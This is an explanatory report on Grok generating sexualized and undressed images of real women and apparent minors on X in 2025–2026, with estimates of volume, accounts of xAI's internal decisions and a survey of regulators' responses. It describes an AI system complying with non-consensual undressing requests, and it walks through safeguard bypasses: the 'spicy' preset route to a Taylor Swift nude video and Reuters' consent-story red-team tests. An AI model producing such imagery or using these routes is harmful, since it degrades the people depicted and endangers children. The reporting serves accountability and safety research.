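# Grok and sexualized images of real people, 2025 to 2026

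## How did Grok come to make sexualized images of real people?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023. It answers questions, writes code and makes pictures and videos. Many people use it on X, the social network (formerly Twitter) that Musk bought in 2022. From the spring of 2025, some X users asked Grok to edit photographs of women to remove their clothes, and it often did. The practice suddenly became popular in the last days of December 2025. Over the next two weeks, users had Grok turn photographs of strangers, celebrities and in some cases children into sexualized pictures, which Grok posted publicly. Lawsuits followed, as did investigations in several countries.

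### The product and the terms

X and xAI are separate companies with the same owner. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's findings from an investigation under the country's private-sector privacy law, gives the fullest official account of their relationship. The two came under one holding company in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the parent of that holding company in February 2026. xAI has since been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, the name used in its *Terms of Service*, but it was still called xAI during the events of 2025 and January 2026.

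People can use Grok through a chat window inside X, through xAI's own Grok app and website, or through the Grok account that xAI runs on X. In the first two, nobody else sees what a user makes unless the user shares it. The Grok account replies within a conversation when a user mentions it there. On a public thread, those replies are public by default, including any images.

An image generator can start from a written description or an existing picture. With only a description, the model can depict a real person only if it learned that person's face in training, which mostly means famous people. To edit a photograph, the user uploads one, or points to one that somebody else has posted, and types the change. The model redraws that part and is meant to keep the rest, including the face, so editing works on anybody who has a photograph online.

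Grok gained the ability to make and edit pictures in stages. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's timeline, it could make pictures from text from August 2024, at first with another company's model and from December with xAI's own, Aurora. The Grok account could make pictures from March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July, xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping the original person's face in an edited image. This also made a woman easier to recognize in a faked picture of her in her underwear.

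Nudification means using AI to alter a photograph so that a real person appears naked or nearly so. A non-consensual intimate image is a sexual or nude image of a real person, authentic or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a minor that is illegal to make or possess. Many of the pictures Grok posted are hard to classify because they showed women in bikinis or underwear rather than nude. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish "intimate" AI imagery of people without their consent, and "intimate" is usually read to mean nude, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Not every sexualized image of an apparent minor meets the legal definition of CSAM.

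### May 2025: requests in the replies

Within weeks of the Grok account gaining the ability to edit photographs, users were asking it to remove women's clothes. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed the requests and alerted the technology site 404 Media, which published *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025). The article describes users replying to photographs that women had posted and asking Grok to undress the women. Grok answered in the same thread with a picture of the woman in a bikini or lingerie, or sometimes with a link to a separate chat that would produce the picture.

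Requests for complete nudity failed. In one exchange that Maiberg quotes, Grok refused a user's request, saying the woman might not have agreed to the change, although Grok had already posted a version of her photograph in which she seemed to be wearing only underwear. Although the reply cited consent, in practice Grok's limit was nudity. Dedicated "nudify" apps went further, as Maiberg points out, but they did not post the picture under the woman's own post.

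The practice was still fairly small. Newcombe, in the Gizmodo article *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, put the number of users making such requests in the dozens and traced the practice to Kenya, where a local news site had already called it a trend. When Phumzile Van Damme, a South African activist, asked Grok to explain itself, it replied with a paragraph about "a gap in our safeguards" and a review of policy. A chatbot will write such a reply for anyone who asks, so it is poor evidence that xAI was reviewing its policy. X did not immediately answer 404 Media's questions.

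After the story ran, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that," according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. The fix does not seem to have lasted. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin cite a June 2025 post, seen more than 27 million times, in which a user complained that Grok was still altering photographs of real women in this way. They also spoke to a person who had worked on Grok's image generator and had often come across requests to undress someone from the spring of 2025 onwards. This person guessed that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. That is one worker's impression, and nobody has published a log to check it against, but it suggests that the block was not working.

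### August 2025: the Taylor Swift video

Grok Imagine's video tool reached paying subscribers at the start of August 2025. It turned a still picture into a short clip under one of four presets: custom, normal, fun and spicy. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that Grok, when asked, described the spicy preset as adding "provocative elements," and that early users found nudity slightly tricky but not impossible to get.

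Jess Weatherbed, a news writer at The Verge, got an explicit video of Taylor Swift from Grok on her first attempt. She chose Swift deliberately, because sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of the singer had drawn millions of views on X and Telegram in January 2024, and X had temporarily blocked searches for her name. Weatherbed told the BBC, in *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*, that she had assumed Swift would be first on any list of protected celebrities.

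The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) sets out what she did:

1. She typed a request for a picture of Swift celebrating at the Coachella music festival with male companions. It contained nothing sexual.
2. Grok returned more than 30 still images, several of them already showing Swift in revealing clothes.
3. She opened one in which Swift wore a skirt and a halter top, and chose to make it into a video.
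4. She picked the spicy preset from the menu and confirmed a year of birth.
5. The tool produced a clip in which Swift pulls off her clothes and dances topless in front of a crowd.

With the same preset, some clips made from other stills in the batch showed Swift only swaying or gesturing at her clothes, while several showed her taking most of them off.

Grok did refuse some requests. When Weatherbed asked outright for nude pictures of Swift or anyone else, the image generator returned blank squares. It would make realistic pictures of children, but the spicy preset added only ordinary movement to them. Evidently one filter checked what users typed and another detected pictures of children. Neither protected Swift, because the preset added nudity without Weatherbed typing a request for it.

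The BBC could not independently verify the reporter's results, though it noted that Gizmodo had obtained similar clips of other famous women, along with some that were blurred or blocked. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who helped draft a British ban on such images, told the BBC that this was misogyny "by design" and that platforms like X had made a deliberate choice not to prevent it. The test supports part of her claim, since xAI did choose to sell a sexual preset. But the blank squares suggest that xAI did not want people to request nudes of Swift by name. The same pattern would appear if xAI had built the preset and failed to check whose likeness went into it, which would be a serious failing even without further intent.

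Its own rules already covered the case. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since January of that year, listed "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" among the things users must not do, along with the sexualization or exploitation of children. But a usage policy binds the customer, and here the customer had asked for a festival scene and pressed a button that xAI provided. (The policy said nothing specific about undressing people. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective from August 2026, expressly forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons.")

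The age check asked only for the user's year of birth. The Verge found that the question appeared once and required no proof. Weatherbed lives in the UK, where the law had since late July 2025 required services showing explicit images to verify age by methods that are "technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair," as quoted by the BBC.

By mid-August, xAI had made spicy mode unavailable for real photographs that users uploaded. The Consumer Federation of America and 14 other organizations acknowledged this limit in a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate. They objected that the tool would still make nude videos from pictures it had generated itself, and that those pictures could look like real people, according to The Verge's *Consumer safety groups are demanding an FTC investigation into Grok’s ‘Spicy’ mode* (2025). The limit was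 sensible but applied to only one preset in one product, and the Grok account on X had been editing strangers' photographs since the spring.

### December 2025: the wave

On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Users could click it, type a change and get the new version in seconds. Musk promoted the feature on Christmas Day with a clip of someone adding two children to a photograph of a couple. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that the person in the picture received no notice, users could not opt out, and artists were already talking about taking their work down.

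Much of the press coverage treats this button as the cause of what followed. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, dates the flood of complaints from the button's release. The timing fits, but the December button made an existing ability more visible rather than adding a new one. As Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) pointed out at the time, the phone app had offered it since at least April, in a menu that appeared when the user pressed and held a picture. The button also sent users to a private space on Grok's own website, and the result stayed there until they downloaded or posted it. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the pictures that caused the outcry came mainly from the Grok account, which answered requests in public threads, but the Commissioner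 still thought that the button had raised the risk.

So the button probably drew attention to an ability that people then used by the older route. Grok's behaviour may also have changed. Fortune (2026) wrote on 6 January that late in December Grok "apparently began granting a large number of user requests" to alter other people's pictures. If xAI had loosened a filter, that would explain a lot, but Fortune's "apparently" leaves it uncertain whether Grok's behaviour changed.

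On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body laid over it. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates the explosion of interest to those posts. The Grok account published about 312,000 images of all kinds in the nine days before them and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them. Musk seems to have made the problem much bigger, but he cannot have started it, since X and xAI told the Canadian investigators that they had learned of it and begun looking into it on 28 December.

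Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) describes what happened to a musician in Rio de Janeiro. Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, she posted a photograph of herself at home with her cat. The next day, she found notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. After she protested publicly, many imitators asked Grok for more explicit ones. She described "feeling shame for a body that is not even mine."

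Much the same happened to another woman who posted about an altered picture of herself. Others told her it had happened to them too, and then she saw users ask Grok for more pictures of her. "It looked like me and it felt like me," she told the BBC in an interview that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried.

In both cases the complaint brought new requests, and the design of the Grok account partly explains why. Nudification tools had existed for years, but as Reuters noted, they were mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels and took some effort or money to use. On X the photograph, the request and the result all appeared in one thread. Anyone reading it could see that the request had worked and how it was worded, then try the same thing on another photograph without leaving the site. The woman in the photograph was often there to see it too, which was presumably part of the appeal for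 some users. Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, told Conger and colleagues that no earlier nudifying tool had reached so many people, been so easy to use or been part of so large a platform.

The companies were slow to say anything. xAI answered Reuters' questions about sexualized images of children with "Legacy Media Lies." Several outlets reported an apology from Grok for an image of two apparent minors that it had posted on 28 December, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) established that Grok generated the apology because a user asked it to. Grok's mention of "lapses in safeguards" in another widely quoted post calls for the same caution. In its first official statement, on 3 January, X promised to remove illegal content and suspend accounts, and warned that people who prompted Grok to make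 such content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that X did not apologize for Grok's part or announce any change to Grok. The first technical restrictions came on 8 January, eleven days after the companies say they learned of the problem.

### Decisions inside xAI

The Washington Post based its account of xAI's change of direction on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and with people familiar with Musk's thinking, some of whom spoke anonymously. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the change began in the spring of 2025, when xAI asked the staff who train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and other disturbing material. Musk left his government post in May and was constantly at the office. He pushed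 to make Grok more popular and championed a measure called "user active seconds," which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Within weeks xAI released Ani, an animated companion with written instructions to be jealous, possessive and sexually forward.

xAI also changed its rules for the staff who trained Grok. It had originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to make it. Two people told the Post that this was no longer the practice by the summer, and a worker on the image generator heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine.

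Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, possibly in breach of the law. Some staff had trouble working out which team at xAI to tell. X found most child abuse imagery by matching uploads against a database of known illegal pictures, but a newly edited picture would have no match in the database. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, signed a letter giving a similar warning in August 2025. Tyler Johnston of the group told Reuters that xAI's image generator had been "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized."

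xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, against dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Siddiqui and colleagues describe that team's job as preventing major harms, such as a user building a cyberweapon, so it is unclear from the team's size how many people at xAI or X were working on image filters. It may be more telling that three of the senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced their departures in early December, a few weeks before the button appeared. A former engineer, Devin Kim, has since sued, alleging that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

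The companies' own documents support the former employees' accounts and are harder to dismiss, since former employees may hold grudges. X and xAI both gave the Privacy Commissioner of Canada their privacy impact assessments, in which a company works out in advance how a product might harm people. X's assessment covered the old Aurora model, and X did not update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI's covered Grok in general but not the Grok account, because xAI reasoned that the account was merely another way into existing services. That reasoning overlooks a difference, since only the account published what it made. xAI did foresee that someone might use realistic fake pictures for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But it rated the occasional sexualized deepfake a "low" risk, given its safeguards, and did not consider what would happen if a great many users tried to make them at once.

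Neither Musk nor xAI responded to the Post's detailed request for comment, and X did not respond to a separate one. Musk had said in January that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts occasionally gets an unexpected result, and that the company then fixes the bug immediately. X and xAI told the Canadian investigators that they had never intended Grok to make sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people, and that "adversarial users" had used innocent-looking words to get round the filters already in place. Some users no doubt did, but on 2 January Reuters found at least 21 cases in which Grok had fully complied with requests to put people in revealing swimwear. The requests it quoted were in plain English, as were those 404 Media had reported eight months earlier.

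## How many images did it make, and did xAI's restrictions stop them?

Outside researchers estimate that the Grok account posted between 1.8 million and 3 million sexualized images on X in about ten days around New Year 2026. Those estimates exclude images people made privately in the Grok app or on the website, which nobody outside the companies can count. The missing private images matter when judging xAI's restrictions, which mostly applied to the public account.

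### The first days

AI Forensics, a nonprofit research group, was among the first to measure the surge in sexualized images. On 2 January its researcher Paul Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account and 20,000 images that the account had made, all dated from 25 December to 1 January. One of Google's Gemini models sorted the images. Bouchaud (2026) reported in *Grok Unleashed* that 53 percent showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. A sample of 100 can easily be off by ten percentage points either way, but the check makes a gross error by the model unlikely.

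The posts give some idea of who was asking. More than 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all the posts asked for an image. Among users who requested images and whose profile picture showed a face, 83 percent appeared to be men, though only three in ten had such a picture. Gemini recognized a public figure in just 6 percent of the images. Most of the people shown were therefore probably ordinary users or minor influencers, and strangers probably requested many of the pictures. (The 97.5 percent covers every kind of request to Grok, including plain questions, so it cannot be read as the share of pictures made without consent.)

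In ten minutes around midday US Eastern Time on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 requests for Grok to put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more, together a little over a quarter of the total. The true rate may have been higher, since most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

By the following week the pace was much faster. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes and social media, followed the account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying," according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reports that Oh found these made up 85 percent of all Grok's images. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, had estimated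 in December that Grok was making roughly one non-consensual sexualized image a minute.

The five other leading websites for such pictures that Oh examined averaged 79 new ones an hour, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair to Grok, because its 6,700 includes pictures that were merely suggestive, while the 79 refers to undressing. But nearly all of the 6,700 would have to be merely suggestive to close the gap.

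### From 20,000 images to three million

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published its estimate on 22 January. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.6 million images publicly on X from 29 December to 8 January. The center took a random sample of 20,000 of them. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify each image by whether it was photorealistic, whether it was sexualized and how old the people in it looked, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). The researchers checked the images of children by hand.

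The step from sample to total is simple multiplication, and the Center's figures, which appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, are enough to repeat it:

- The model classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualized, or 64.975 percent. Applied to a total of about 4,621,000 images, that gives 3,002,712.
- The researchers found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, or 0.505 percent. The same total gives 23,338.

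Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X. With a sample this large, chance alone would shift the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is much rougher because it is based on only 101 images. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000, so the figure of 23,338 is more precise than the data justify.

The model's mistakes add more uncertainty. Red Hot Cyber reports that it had an F1 score of 95 percent, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were correctly flagged with the share of true cases the model caught. At that rate, there might be around 150,000 wrong flags and as many missed images over the whole period, though these errors would partly cancel out in the total. For the images of children, manual checks removed wrong flags but could not recover images the model had missed.

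The definition matters more than either kind of error. The Center counted as sexualized any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual pose or situation, or in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing," according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It did not look at the requests or the original photographs. The count would include a picture of a woman who had Grok change the colour of her own swimsuit, or of an invented person in a bikini. The Center could not tell which pictures were edits, which had been sexualized to begin with, or which had the consent of the person shown, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. So the three million is an estimate of how many sexualized pictures the account posted. Nobody knows how many were non-consensual, although the replies Bouchaud collected suggest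 a great many were.

### Why the totals differ

Conger and colleagues made their own estimate for the New York Times. They ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by eye. At least 41 percent were probably sexualized images of women. The same share of the 4.4 million images that Grok's account posted from 31 December to 8 January would be 1.8 million.

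The hourly rates below for the Center and for Conger and colleagues are averages over the whole of each period.

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Share sexualized | Sexualized images an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% (minimal attire) | No estimate |
| Genevieve Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | One day's posts | 85% | 6,700 |
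| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | 65% | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | 41% (women only) | 8,300 |

The Center and the Times started from nearly the same number of images, so their estimates differ almost entirely because of the share they counted as sexualized. The Times counted only women and meant its figure to be conservative, while the Center also counted men and children. The Independent puts the Center's figure for women alone at almost two million, which would bring the two estimates close together. The Center is a campaigning group, and Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. (A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January.) The Times's similar result is therefore a useful check on the Center's, since it came from different models and a much larger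 set of images.

Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the others because they combine the highest share with the lowest hourly rate. If 6,700 images an hour were 85 percent of the total, the account was posting about 7,900 images an hour, whereas the Times's total works out at about 20,000. The account may have posted less on the day Oh studied, but more likely the collection missed many posts, in which case 6,700 is too low. Bouchaud's share may be lower because most of the period it covers came before the surge.

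Even the lowest total is very large by the standards of earlier deepfake sites. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for fake sexual imagery, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its height in 2023. Those videos were sexual, though, and most of what Grok posted was probably much milder.

### Images of children

Bouchaud's 2 percent is the share of images showing anyone who looked 18 or younger, in any clothing, and would include some 18-year-olds. Bouchaud reviewed those images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 percent of the full sample. In many cases, teenagers had posted a picture of themselves with a harmless request, and other users then asked Grok for something else. The Center counted 101 images, about three times as many, in a sample of the same size, but its sample covered later dates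 and it used a broader definition.

The Center counted images that "appear to depict children," according to its statement quoted in SpaceDaily, rather than CSAM. Its researchers took steps to avoid viewing anything that might be illegal. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* quotes the Center using looser language, calling Grok "an industrial-scale machine for the production of sexual abuse material," which readers could easily take as a claim about the law.

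The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, said on 8 January that its analysts had found criminal images of children that appeared to come from Grok Imagine. Users of a dark web forum had boasted of making such material with it. The analysts judged that the images would be child sexual abuse material under UK law, according to the charity's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). This is evidence that people used Grok to make illegal images, but it doesn't show how many they made, and it concerns Grok Imagine rather than the public Grok account.

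Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok." The Center's count does not refute him, because an image of someone in swimwear was enough to be included. The Foundation's finding is harder to reconcile with his statement, if the statement is read as a claim about what Grok made rather than what he knew. X was also slow to remove images. On 15 January, 29 percent of the Center's 101 images were still on the site, and Engadget reported that pictures stayed available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts.

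### What people made on the website and in the app

On 7 January, Wired reported on about 800 items from the Grok website and app that AI Forensics had reviewed. Users had made them privately, but Google had indexed them, so anyone could find them by searching (heise online, *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*). They were far more explicit than the pictures on X and included full nudity and sexual acts, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

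We cannot infer from the 800 items what share of Grok's private output was sexual. A search engine usually finds a page because somebody has linked to it, and people who share links to their Grok creations may differ from people who keep them private. Some of the sharers may have belonged to groups devoted to defeating Grok's filters, such as a Telegram channel with thousands of members that 404 Media described the same week. The items do show that the website and app would make pornographic material that the public account generally would not, so it mattered which of them xAI chose to restrict.

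### The restrictions

At first, the company gave little public sign that restrictions were coming. On 2 January Musk posted laughing emojis in response to edited pictures of famous people, including himself, in bikinis. Four days later Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said engagement was the highest in the company's history, but did not mention the images.

The first restriction was a paywall, which meant the Grok account would make images only for paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date it to 8 January and most other outlets to 9 January, presumably because of time zones. The number of images dropped sharply, but Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still have the account undress people. The paywall also covered only one way of reaching the image generator. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites The Verge's finding that free users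 could still get to it through the Grok website, the mobile app and the edit button on X. According to Briefly's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it*, which carries text from The Verge, Grok replied on X that only subscribers could generate images, although free users still had direct access there.

On 14 January X announced a stricter limit. In a statement quoted by The Christian Post, it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" worldwide, including for paying subscribers. X also promised further blocks in places where such images are illegal, but didn't say which places. In describing the worldwide limit, X again named only the Grok account, so it is unclear whether the limit also applied to the edit button on X. Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still let users make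 sexual content in private.

In January, 28 advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores, but neither company did. Ding and colleagues note that NBC News reported on 14 April that Apple had threatened to remove the app over the sexualized deepfakes.

### What happened when people tested them

On the public account, the restrictions mostly worked. AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January and found that fewer than 10 percent of the account's images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. But X did not announce its ban until the 14th. A paywall would explain why the account made fewer images, but it is less clear why it would so sharply reduce the share showing minimal attire. xAI had probably already tightened a filter before X announced the ban.

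The restrictions left some gaps. In the week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine material that seemed to show minors, and reported it to French regulators.

Reuters tested the chatbot directly, and The Independent reported the results in *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters in the US and the UK, six men and three women, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and invented stories in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. Some stories described the person as shy or a survivor of abuse. The reporters did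 not ask for full nudity or sex acts.

In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had told Grok that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but with so few requests the difference could be due to chance, and Reuters could not establish whether xAI had changed anything. When Grok did not comply, it called the request inappropriate only seven times, and often gave an error message, returned pictures of somebody else or did not answer.

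Reuters put the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. This is the most damaging part of the test for xAI, because it shows that chatbots could recognize what was wrong with the requests. The reporters had stated outright that the person had not consented. The test does not measure how often real users succeeded, because the reporters wrote their requests to probe a weakness.

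At least one of the successful requests came from a reporter in London, who said the pictures were for sharing around the office as a joke. A lawyer told Reuters that users in Britain can be prosecuted for making sexualized images of someone without consent. Any blocks X had introduced for countries where such images are illegal did not stop that request. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about the results, including whether they had changed Grok between the two rounds. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies," as it had at the start of January.

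## What have regulators and governments done?

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within about three weeks. The UK and the European Union opened investigations into X, but by early December 2026 neither had decided whether X broke the law. Canada's Privacy Commissioner found in June that Grok's image tools had violated the country's privacy law. New laws against nudification took effect in the UK and the EU during the year, though only the EU's clearly addresses general-purpose tools like Grok.

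### The blocks in Southeast Asia

Indonesia acted first, on 10 January, when its minister of communication and digital affairs, Meutya Hafid, announced a temporary block on Grok and called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's communications regulator suspended access the next day because of the sexually explicit images. The Philippines followed on 16 January. Its Department of Information and Communications Technology said it believed Grok had broken the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009 and the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012.

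The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI promised to remove tools that raised concerns about child safety. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X said it had added safety measures to Grok. Indonesia restored access on 1 February.

It is hard to say what the blocks achieved. Indonesia and Malaysia acted a few days before X announced its worldwide limit on editing pictures of real people, but several other governments were also pressing X that week. The promises are also hard to check. In late January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access, Reuters reporters in the US and the UK were still getting sexualized pictures from Grok. Grok may have behaved differently in the Philippines, but any changes xAI made for the two governments had not fixed it everywhere.

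Japan's Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and asked for improvements, but the country's AI Promotion Act carries no penalties. A week later, X had not replied.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January 2026 and gave it until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). X met the deadline. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content.

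The Act does not ask Ofcom to rule on individual pictures. Ofcom has to decide whether X ran its service properly, and at the start that meant finding out whether X had:

- assessed the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, and updated that assessment before any significant change to the service;
- taken appropriate steps to keep "priority" illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images and CSAM, away from people in the UK;
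- removed illegal content swiftly once it knew about it;
- paid regard to protecting users from breaches of privacy law;
- assessed the risks to children, and used highly effective age checks to keep them from seeing pornography.

Evidence from elsewhere is relevant to two of these. X was late to update its privacy assessment for Grok Imagine. The Act requires a separate risk assessment, but a company that neglected one may well have neglected the other. X was also slow to remove sexualized images of apparent children, though Ofcom would have to show that the images were illegal and that X knew about them.

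At first Ofcom also considered investigating xAI, which runs the Grok app and website. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained why it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. The Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. When the Grok account posts a picture in a thread on X, other users see it, so X's duties under the Act apply. Someone who makes the same picture in the Grok app is interacting only with a chatbot. The Act's duties on illegal content do not cover that picture unless the chatbot searched the web to produce it or users can share it with each other on the service.

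Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, summarizes this as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Ofcom's statement was slightly narrower, because the regulator was still considering whether to investigate xAI's compliance with the rules on age checks for pornography. Ofcom could therefore examine whether children were able to see a pornographic picture on Grok's website, but not whether the woman in the picture had agreed to it. AI Forensics had found the most explicit material on Grok's website and app.

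Ofcom continued with the case against X. It sent X legally binding requests for information and, on 17 February, announced what it called a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X. Its researchers were to test the service in February and March with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom has given no results from the audit on its case page. (In May it accepted commitments from X on hate and terrorist content, but those have nothing to do with Grok.)

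On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), its staff found that accounts without a verified age could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the duties on content harmful to children, without making any finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content and on how X handles complaints about it. It said the age-check problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the case. The investigation still covers sexualized images of children that meet the legal definition of CSAM, because CSAM is illegal content.

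The next formal step, if Ofcom takes it, is a provisional notice of contravention. Ofcom issues one when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a company has failed in a duty, and the notice sets out its views and evidence. X could then respond in full before Ofcom made a final decision. In October Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update later in the year. As of 2 December, nearly eleven months after the investigation began, its case page showed no such update and no provisional notice.

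If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order X to take specific steps and fine it up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom had used its powers on a much smaller scale before this case. By January it had issued six fines under the Act, including one against a nudification site that lacked proper age checks. The first fine to reach £1 million was against a pornography company.

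Ofcom can also ask a court for "business disruption measures," which could require payment providers or advertisers to stop dealing with X, or internet providers to block it in the UK. Ofcom can apply for these only in the most serious cases of ongoing non-compliance, and the court must find the order proportionate and needed to prevent significant harm. X restricted the Grok account in January, so Ofcom would need evidence that serious failings had continued, which makes a fine look much more likely than a block.

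### The European Commission's investigation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks their services create. The European Commission enforces the law against these platforms. In January it ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into X.

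The European Commission's announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), sets out two main issues. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of illegal content, harm related to gender-based violence, and harm to physical and mental well-being. It is also examining whether X sent it a special risk assessment before introducing Grok functions that critically changed those risks. X could fail on the second point even if it had promptly removed every illegal image. X has said that it tightened restrictions on Grok's image tools and took steps to reduce the circulation of such images.

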